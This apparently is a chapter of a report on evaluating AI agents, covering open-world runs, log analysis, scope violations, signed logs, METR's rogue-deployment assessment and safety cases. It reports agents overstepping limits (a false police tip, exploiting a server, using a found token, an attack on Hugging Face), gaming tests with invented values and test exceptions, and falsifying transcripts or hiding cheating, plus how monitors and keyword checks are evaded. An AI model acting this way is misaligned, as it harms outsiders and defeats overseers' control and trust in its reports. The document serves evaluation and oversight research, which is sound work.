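A single success shows that an agent can publish an app, provided the people who helped didn't do the hard part. But it is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt.

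Single runs are also a poor way to rank agents. Suppose one agent publishes its app 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. If each tries once, there is a 45% chance that only the better agent succeeds, a 5% chance that only the worse one does, and a 50% chance that they tie.

Selective publication weakens the evidence. If ten teams each try a task that agents complete 10% of the time, at least one team has a 65% chance of succeeding, and that team has the most reason to write about it. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that often only the people who ran an evaluation had described it, with little independent checking.

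A clean run is even weaker evidence that an agent respects its limits. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on the live internet, agents overstepped in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a single run would look clean 92% of the time, and ten runs would all look clean more than 40% of the time. An open-world evaluation can therefore reveal that an agent widens its access, but a few clean runs can't rule it out.

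One clear advantage of the method over a benchmark is that its result does not depend on permissions staying fixed. A reader of the transcript can note when the agent gained new access, what it used the access for and whether the outcome depended on it. The reader may still miss things, because the transcript of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Comparing and repeating the results

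Nobody can repeat the App Store run exactly, because Apple's rules, its review queue and the rest of the internet keep changing. An agent that attempts the task next year might find the published account of the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs so that other researchers can at least check the analysis.

They also recommend that evaluators state which ability they are measuring. Their example is a C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote for about $20,000. Its ability to compile the Linux kernel impressed people who compared it with what agents had done before, but people who compared it with the work of a competent compiler engineer were disappointed. The two groups were judging different things, and the experiment had not made clear which it was meant to test.

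Evaluators should also record when and why each person stepped in, and report the cost. Where they can afford more attempts, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget alongside the best result. These practices would make published results easier to compare, but single runs would still be an unreliable way to rank agents. A hundred App Store runs would give a usable success rate, but they would cost about $100,000 and give Apple's reviewers a hundred trivial apps to review.

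### Longer tasks in a prepared environment

Open-world evaluations are realistic partly because they are long, and a long evaluation doesn't require a live connection. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, in areas such as scientific research, software engineering, formal proof and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

The agent works in one container, where it can run its own tests. It submits its work to a separate container that holds the hidden grading material and sends back feedback, such as a score or a diagnosis. The agent can then revise and resubmit. The evaluators also score the work at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the results, to track its progress between submissions.

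Averaged over all the tasks, progress followed an S-shaped curve:

B(t) = M / (1 + (h/t)^β)

B(t) is the best score so far after t hours, M is the ceiling the agent is approaching, h is the number of hours it takes to get halfway to M, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With M = 60, h = 2 and β = 1, an agent scores 30 after two hours, about 51 after 12 and about 55 after 24.

The curve fitted all five models very closely. Fitted to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point. The researchers also found that frontier agents' learning speed during a task has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

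The close fit is not very remarkable. A best-so-far score can never fall, so an average over many tasks will rise fairly smoothly, and three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. The forecasts are more useful because they could let evaluators stop an expensive run early. They apply only to averages, since progress on individual tasks included long plateaus and sudden jumps.

The separate grading container is a sensible precaution for an agent that can widen its access. But the design assumes that the boundary holds for 12 hours or more, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger budgets. A sudden jump in the score looks the same on the curve whether it comes from a good idea or a shortcut.

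### Tasks that change between rounds

A fixed set of tasks also stops being informative once agents have mastered it. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* with CUA-SEE, which rewrites tasks based on how agents perform. It starts from OSWorld, whose tasks cover less than 20% of the features in the benchmark's main desktop applications.

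After each round, CUA-SEE sets aside runs that failed because of a faulty setup and uses the remaining results to write versions of the tasks that are harder or cover more features. It can also look for the limit of one agent's ability by writing tasks for that agent, making them harder after a pass and easier after a failure. Each new task needs a new grader. One AI agent writes the grader's checks while another completes the task without seeing them, and each then reviews the other's work.

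The table shows the percentage of tasks on which four of the five tested agents earned full marks.

| Agent | Original tasks | First revision | Fourth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89 | 41 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80 | 38 | 16 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73 | 35 | 16 |

With partial credit, the average for all five agents fell from 60.6 on the first revision to 47.5 on the fourth, while the tasks grew to cover 3.65 times as many software features. The agents had not become worse, so scores from different versions of the tasks are not comparable. The revisions gave the benchmark room to measure future progress, but the fourth separates current agents less well than the original tasks did, with the four pass rates spanning six points instead of 16. The graders agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, so grading errors may also explain some of the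 decline in scores.

CUA-SEE's graders can check for side effects that a task prohibits, which would help detect an agent that oversteps its scope, but only if the task specifies the side effect and the application records it. CUA-SEE and *EdgeBench* deal mainly with learning and with benchmarks that have become too easy, and neither is designed to measure whether an agent changes its own permissions.

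### Anthropic's tests reach real public services

Prepared environments can't show how an agent deals with real institutions, but live access exposes people who never agreed to take part. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal evaluations and staff use. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure, emphasises that these cases, unlike the earlier security incidents, arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

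In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it used the police tip form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

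The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, ten weeks later, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

Anyone could use the form, so Haiku did not widen its access by using it. Its permissions covered the action, but its instructions left the scope unclear. In other cases, models gained access they had not been given. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university tool it needed, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

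Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists models using link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents and says those found so far had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

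Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. It also moved some public benchmarks offline and stopped running others. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its security tests.

Better instructions might have prevented some of these cases. Anthropic thinks evaluators could have stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly. But it also points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so a test with perfectly clear instructions would leave out a common condition of real use.

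Monitoring has a similar gap. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The police tip fits neither description, because Haiku was supposed to be online and filling in a form is not an escape attempt. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its tests. Those tests were necessary, but they are weak evidence of how the tools would handle a kind of action nobody has seen yet.

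### Keeping outsiders safe

Kapoor and colleagues say that a real environment can become cheaper to use than an elaborate imitation. This may be true of the evaluator's budget, but it leaves out the burden on other people, such as the time Apple's staff spend reviewing a test app.

The App Store experiment had some protections. The agent ran in an isolated virtual machine, the team checked its progress every day, and a person had to approve the app's public release. Two rehearsals stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue. These precautions were sensible, but daily checks were too slow to protect anyone outside the test, because the agent submitted its forms, with the invented phone number, within an hour of starting work.

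Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reading logs afterwards is not enough, and recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags problems as they happen. They cite AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursuing open-ended goals tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Their six recommendations do not include consent from outsiders, a spending limit or a written list of whom the agent may contact. They recommend reporting costs but not capping them. They told Apple's security team about their results four weeks before publishing, which gave Apple time to prepare for a wave of automated submissions but was not a request for consent.

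Open-world evaluations suit stricter safeguards because they involve few runs and already allow people to intervene. An evaluator could agree the test with the organisations involved, let the agent connect only to them and cap its spending. A person could also approve every form or message before the agent sends it. A reviewer could have caught the fake phone number on Apple's form this way. The evaluator would record these approvals with the other interventions, and a rejected message would still show what the agent had tried to send.

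These safeguards have drawbacks. An agent may behave better when it has evidence that a person will read its messages. The approval step protects outsiders only if the agent has no other route to the internet, so the evaluator still needs to run the agent in a secure sandbox. Getting consent can spoil the test if it alerts the people who deal with the agent, though a company could agree in advance without telling the individual reviewers.

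None of this would have worked for Haiku's test, because evaluators can't ask for consent from the owners of pages that a program picks at random. They could run that kind of test on stored copies of web pages, where submitting a form has no effect on anyone, and keep live access for the few tasks that depend on how a real institution responds, such as getting an app through Apple's review.

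## What should an evaluation report besides a score?

People who run open-world evaluations read the transcripts closely because one or two runs are too few for a meaningful average. Benchmark evaluators also have transcripts, often thousands, but usually publish only the share of tasks passed. If an agent can widen its access during a run, readers can't tell from that share which environment the agent was working in. The transcript often shows this, so reading it is part of the measurement.

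### What a pass rate leaves out

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general case for log analysis, by which they mean systematically examining what an agent received, did and submitted. They argue that people draw three conclusions from a score, each of which can be wrong in ways that a pass rate can't reveal.

| Conclusion | What can undermine it | Example |
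|---|---|---|
| The agent has the tested ability (internal validity) | Shortcuts raise the score; missing tools, faulty graders and refusals lower it | An overly strict grader understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench by 17% |
| The ability carries over to real work (external validity) | Small budgets, unsuitable scaffolds, poor work that still passes | Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench |
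| The agent is safe to use | Costly or forbidden actions on the way to a correct result | Web agents broke a policy in nearly 40% of their successful tasks |

Evaluators first choose which conclusion to test. Someone searching for a rare, dangerous action mainly needs to avoid missing cases, while someone estimating a rate also has to control false alarms. Next, they check that the log is complete. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 failed runs, and reviewers could not settle five cases from the released evidence. Evaluators then write a rubric, have a language model apply it, and compare the model's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to write the rubric. Finally, they compare how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures, because a shortcut that appears only in failed runs has not inflated the score.

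Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer requests under a written policy while a language model plays the customer. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Their score, pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score over 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents completed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

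The team first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks will raise any score. But the team also checked each task by hand, and a separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the team had also flagged.

Reading the transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. That comparison covers only 13 tasks.

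A language model that reads transcripts may itself be an unreliable grader. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, but their results support this only when people check the labels. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the airline tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 12 sound tasks, and relying on Claude alone would have discarded nine.

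### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

One large published example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The team checked 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check transcripts against a rubric. People reviewed 116 of the cases Docent flagged and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. The team did not measure how many cases Docent missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

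On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web searches, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases, the agent did not use the answers. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research results, some agents made up plausible values. One edited a script that would not run and inserted invented numbers.

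A benchmark would record most of the unsafe actions as ordinary failures. On τ-Bench Airline, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another paid a $200 refund when the rules allowed $100. An agent that makes such a mistake gets the same score of zero as one that admits it can't help, although the airline would much prefer the second.

These airline examples come from a scaffold whose scores the team had to throw away because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained real test tasks. The team discovered the leak only through log analysis, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The wrong charges are still evidence of what the agents did.

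### What agent evaluations record now

Few evaluations record enough to show how an agent handled its limits. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 87 recorded whether the agent had broken its specification or had an effect outside its scope. Only 26 recorded stopping safely as a separate outcome, and only 20 recorded both. Seventy-nine counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. One person did most of the coding, and a second reader agreed only moderately on several questions. However, Bouke's conclusions hold even if every doubtful case is coded the opposite way.

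Bouke also wants evaluators to record attempts separately from effects. The chance that an agent gets outside its scope at a given step is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Someone who saw only the successes would think the second model much better behaved, when it was mainly better contained. The split isn't perfectly clean, because an agent may try more often where it has seen an opening.

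Sandboxes can collect much of this automatically. *SkillAudit* (2026), a system for testing agents' add-on skills, uses a sandbox that logs every tool call, change to file permissions and request to an outside network, and includes these logs in its report.

### A worked report

The benchmark, agents and figures in the report below are invented for illustration. Two agents each attempt the same 200 software repair tasks once. Both can run commands, edit one folder and install packages through an internal service, but neither has internet access. The prompt includes an instruction to work only on the assigned program, and the agents have a tool for reporting a problem and stopping. After the runs, the evaluators discover a flaw in the package service that made the grader and other runs reachable.

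| Line of the report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Headline score** | **140 of 200 (70%)** | **140 of 200 (70%)** |
| Passes inside scope | 138 | 112 |
| Passes outside scope | 2 | 28 |
| Failures: stopped or reported the problem | 31 | 4 |
| Failures: ran out of budget | 9 | 38 |
| Failures: submitted incorrect work | 20 | 18 |
| Runs with an attempt to gain access outside scope | 5 | 61 |
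| Runs in which the agent gained that access | 3 | 41 |
| Outside systems contacted | None | A code-hosting site in 17 runs, a company's server in one |
| Grader | Not reached | Read in 6 runs |
| Other runs | Not reached | Notes from them read in 9 runs |

A pass counts as outside scope here if the agent gained access outside its scope at any point in the run, even if it didn't need that access to pass. This rule is strict, but it means the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether the agent would have passed without that access.

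The headline scores are equal, but agent A did the intended work on 69% of the tasks and agent B on 56%. The main difference is that B tried to get past the boundary in 30.5% of its runs and A in 2.5%. Their attempts succeeded about equally often, in three of five cases for A and 41 of 61 for B. B also contacted a company's server, which someone has to investigate as a possible incident regardless of the score. Some of B's runs were not independent, so the usual standard error does not apply to its score.

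A's 31 stops are harder to judge. They were good decisions if those tasks were impossible, but a more persistent agent might have solved some of them without leaving its scope. The report should therefore state which tasks have a known solution inside the scope. It should also give the model version, the date, the budget and whether the agent knew its budget. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the evaluations did not state whether the agent knew. The version matters because a provider can change the model behind a name, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in one case.

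Real agents can differ in this way too. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which an agent can capture the flag only by breaking the stated scope. Each agent attempted the tasks first with permission to use any route, which measured capability, and then with the scope in force. Claude Opus 4.8 captured the flag in 81% of the unrestricted runs and stayed within scope in 70% of the restricted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly as capable, at 71%, but stayed within scope only 34% of the time. Two other models tied on capability at 54.4% and stayed within scope in 55% and 65% of runs, but with 30 tasks that difference could easily be chance.

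A pass-or-fail check missed most of the violations. Captured flags proved 227 violations, and a language model that read the other transcripts marked 331 more as violations. In 46 of those 331, the agent obtained the flag by a forbidden route but did not submit it.

### Void, fail or count separately

Designers have to decide what to do with a pass outside scope. Each choice gives the invented agents different scores.

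| Treatment of passes outside scope | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Void them and leave them out of the total | 69.7% | 65.1% |
| Count them as failures | 69.0% | 56.0% |

Voiding runs in which an agent leaves its scope favours agents that do so mainly on hard tasks, as OpenAI's agents did. A run should be void only for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, such as a power failure. Bouke similarly requires that any limit used to cut runs short be part of the design and not depend on what the agent has done. To learn what B could have done honestly, evaluators can close the route and rerun those 28 tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp.

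Counting these passes as failures suits a customer who wants to know how often the agent does the job within the rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for web agents, already reports such a figure, called completion under policy. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives the formula:

CuP = (1/N) × Σ CᵢPᵢ

The completion rate under policy counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking any policy. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, agents broke at least one policy in about 38% of the tasks they completed, so the ordinary completion rate was about 1.6 times the rate under policy.

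But this figure alone would mislead a security team, because they would read B's 28 zeros as inability when the zeros show that B can break out. The figure also doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped and asked for help from one that broke into a server.

An evaluation should count passes outside scope separately and publish both numbers, here 56% inside and 14% outside. If a leaderboard can show only one number, it should show passes inside scope divided by all tasks, since the benchmark is supposed to measure the intended work. A test of dangerous capability should add the two percentages together.

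Each of these rules depends on correctly identifying the passes outside scope. When an expert checked a sample of the violations that the *ScopeBench* judge had flagged, 72% were real. The judge had missed no violations in the transcripts checked. If B's 28 flagged passes had the same error rate, about eight would be within scope, and B's score inside scope would be 60%, not 56%. A person should confirm each case before an agent loses a pass. Caldwell and colleagues paid an average of 23 cents per transcript for the judge's first reading, or about $46 for 200 runs of similar length.

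### Whether to tell the agent its scope

An agent that hasn't been told its scope can break it by mistake. NIST recommends putting clear rules in the prompt, partly because this makes comparisons between models fairer. AISI uses a definition of cheating, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026), that covers out-of-scope actions as well as those the rules explicitly forbid, so an agent could cheat by breaking a limit that nobody had mentioned.

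A single sentence in the prompt can change an evaluation's result, so a report that gives a score without the prompt is incomplete. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with a deliberately wrong test, so that the only way to pass was to write code that made an exception for that test. The model did so on 22 of 60 tasks. The number fell to eight when the prompt mentioned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to six when it mentioned a human reviewer, and to one when it told the model not to make exceptions for tests. The model did as well as before on the normal versions of the tasks.

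Telling agents their scope does not guarantee that they will stay within it. The agents in *ScopeBench* knew their limits and still crossed them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because every task was impossible to complete within the rules. A formal list of rules did not work consistently better than a casual message.

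A designer can run some tasks with the scope stated and others without, and report the results separately. The first group shows whether the agent follows a limit it knows about, and the second shows how it behaves when the user forgets to set one. Both differ from the unrestricted condition in *ScopeBench*, which allowed the agent to use any route.

The report should also state whether the agent had an approved way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a collection of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set. According to Bouke, this fell to 9% when the model could flag a task for human review. The benchmark did not record how often the model used that option, so we can't tell whether it flagged tasks it would otherwise have cheated on or whether having the option changed how it approached the tasks.

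### Records that the agent can't edit

All of this assumes the transcript is accurate, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the record where the agent can't reach it. In *Truthgate*, each agent works in a container without a network connection. A program on the host computer, outside the container, signs a log of every tool call, and the host keeps its own count of network traffic. After the container stops, the host copies out the agent's work and runs hidden tests on it.

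Ghosh demonstrated the benefit of a signed log with a scripted attack. Rewriting the transcript inside the container hid two commands from a simple keyword check, but the signed log still contained them. This shows that the design works, but it isn't evidence that agents often tamper with their transcripts. Sonnet 5.5 never edited its transcript in the 40 runs in which it could have.

Even an accurate record has to be checked for cheating. In Ghosh's main experiment, fixed rules applied to the host's records caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model caught all 55. But these cheats were easy to spot, and the language model did just as well from the agents' final reports alone, because every agent that cheated admitted it when asked for a report. When they weren't asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned their cheating in none of 52 cases. An evaluation that counts the runs in which an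 agent reported a problem should therefore state whether the agent was asked for a report.

Other evidence suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on such honesty. AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during security tests and found their answers unreliable. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often did not reason in writing about the cheating either. Written reasoning can also mislead, as when a monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated. It is safer to judge the actions first without the reasoning, then use the reasoning to help explain them.

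Keeping the log outside the sandbox protects it only until an agent escapes the sandbox. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the log should be on a separate machine that accepts new entries from the test but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. A log of tool calls may also miss what a program does after the agent starts it on someone else's computer. Network records can capture some of that activity.

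None of this protects against a dishonest evaluator, who controls the host and the signing keys. Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders must trust the evaluator's claim that the keys never left the host. An evaluator could reduce the problem by sending a digital fingerprint of each log to an outside organisation as the tests run, which would expose any later changes to the logs.

Outsiders also need the logs to check the figures. Developers may object that publishing the logs would reveal test answers, trade secrets or personal data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. A table like the one for agents A and B reveals much less than a transcript, so a developer could publish one with every score and share the logs only with reviewers.

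## Can the assessment cover the system in use instead of a test?

Even complete logs cover only a test, and an agent in real use usually has different permissions. It may be able to read a company's email or run code on the company's servers. A person or a monitoring program may also stop it before it does harm. Some assessments therefore examine the model together with its real permissions, its monitoring and the organisation that runs it. They produce a written judgement about risk instead of a score.

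### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published the broadest assessment of this kind, its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. METR examined whether AI companies could lose control of the agents they use internally. Specifically, it assessed whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. *Progress Report* (2026) explains how METR combined three kinds of evidence. To start a rogue deployment, an agent needs the ability, the inclination and an opportunity that the company's safeguards leave open.

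METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of what agents did for them. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

METR judged agents' inclinations mainly from records of what they had done, and also considered what their training had rewarded. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

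Opportunity depends on whether anyone would notice and intervene. Information about the models' architecture showed that the most capable ones could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so a monitor can read it. The companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. METR also tested some of these safeguards from inside Anthropic and found weaknesses that current models would struggle to exploit.

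METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These conclusions depend on both the agent and how well the company would respond, so no pass rate could support them. The same model could be a greater risk at a company that never read its logs.

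### What the 44 incidents can show

Much of the evidence about inclination comes from 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

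METR graded each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope, and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

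Real incidents are less artificial than a honeypot test, but they cannot show how often such incidents occur. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own evaluations because they looked interesting in a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. Nobody knows how many runs the public cases came from, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The collection is also a poor way to compare companies, because the number of incidents from each may mainly reflect how much it publishes. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded where each incident belonged within its tier, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself.

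The events of July 2026 partly tested METR's conclusions. OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment, but the agents organised the attack without permission, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect them to it. OpenAI was able to stop the runs, although there is no sign that the agents had prepared to resist. The unauthorised attack and the successful shutdown both fit what METR had written in May.

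The reassuring finding about logs held up less well, because some of those agents falsified parts of their transcripts, although crudely. In October, METR warned that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. The original assessment covered February and March, and the main model in the July attack was still in training in May. This kind of assessment can account for real access, but it covers only the access and models that exist at the time. METR therefore favours repeating it periodically instead of assessing each model once, at its public release.

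### Finding out why an agent did it

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies log all incidents of this kind and select the worst for closer study. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause.

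Investigators can't answer these questions from transcripts alone. They would need to run the models themselves, recreate the circumstances, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also ask for ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts. Its August investigation at OpenAI, in which it could not run the internal model, was one of these.

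People outside the company usually have even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out potentially sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history.

One reason for doing this is that the same action can have very different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not by itself prove that a model is misaligned, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic, however, first blamed its incidents mainly on the test infrastructure, then judged the models' behaviour misaligned after replaying the transcripts.

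The cause also affects whether the model's other scores can be trusted. If the model learned during training that working around obstacles earns a reward, it may do the same in benchmarks nobody has examined closely. If it attacked a real company only because of one misleading prompt, its other scores may be sound. Anthropic's comparison of differently trained versions of Mythos 5 shows that a developer can investigate these causes, but outsiders could not have run that experiment without Anthropic's help.

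### A safety case and one more permission

A safety case argues in advance that a system is safe enough in a stated use, unlike an investigation, which explains harm after it has happened. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The stated use has to include the agent's permissions, because a new permission can undermine a claim that had seemed well supported.

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent can read the code and propose changes, but publishing them requires a password that only certain employees have. The company's main claim is that the agent will not publish unapproved code. The company then lets the agent read the staff chat to look up bug reports.

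| Part of the argument | Before | After the agent can read the chat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot publish code itself | It has no publishing password | It may find a password that an employee posted in the chat |
| A reviewer catches bad changes | Applies to every change | Does not apply to changes published with a found password |
| The agent would not misuse a password | Matters little, since it has none | Matters a great deal, and requires a test with passwords left in the chat |
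| A monitor would stop an unapproved change | A backup | May be the only remaining barrier |

The new permission allows reading only, and the company's settings would still show that the agent has no right to publish. But the agent may now be able to turn one permission into another. The estimate for honeypot tests, the chance of an opening multiplied by the chance of misuse, needs one more factor:

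P(unapproved change) = P(password found) × P(misuse | password found) × P(monitor misses it)

Suppose the agent finds a working password in one task in 100 and misuses it 1.6% of the time, the highest rate among the newest models in Siren. If it does 50,000 tasks a year, it will try to publish unapproved code about eight times. A monitor that catches nine attempts in ten would let through 0.8 a year. If the company also removed most passwords from the chat, so that the agent found a password in only one task in 1,000, the figure would fall to 0.08. The company could not estimate any of these figures from the agent's score on a repair benchmark.

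These figures are invented, and a real company would have to measure or estimate its own. It would need a honeypot test to estimate misuse and a trial with planted passwords to see what the monitor catches. A safety case still needs test results, including some from the kinds of test whose weaknesses earlier sections describe. It shows which results matter for a given decision, but it can also give a false impression of rigour, because the people who write it choose the claims and usually want to use the system.

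According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also reconsiders at least every six months whether the reports need updating. The rule on integrations covers access that a person grants. If an agent finds a password, nobody will know to revise the report unless a monitor detects it, so the safety case has to allow for permissions that the agent might gain by itself.

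### Reviews from research to release

In November 2026, OpenAI set out a requirement for a safety review of both a model and its safeguards each time the model moves to a new stage of use. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, summarises the three stages.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
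| Staff use | Employees' ordinary work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (the model behaving as its developer intends) alone to prevent harm. When a model moves to staff use, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model gets around security limits, and replays records of real work with its coding product to see how the model tends to behave.

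The main advantage over a single review before release is that OpenAI must consider the risk to its own systems earlier. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a review before release would never have covered it. But a review before staff use would not have stopped the attack either, because the model was still in the research stage, where containment was supposed to provide the protection. OpenAI therefore also had to rebuild its test infrastructure.

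A review is only useful if it can stop a release. In September, before it published this scheme, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That is good evidence that a safety judgement can override a launch plan, but weaker evidence that the bar is set at the right level, since OpenAI both sets it and decides whether a model has met it. An internal advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

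### What companies let outsiders see

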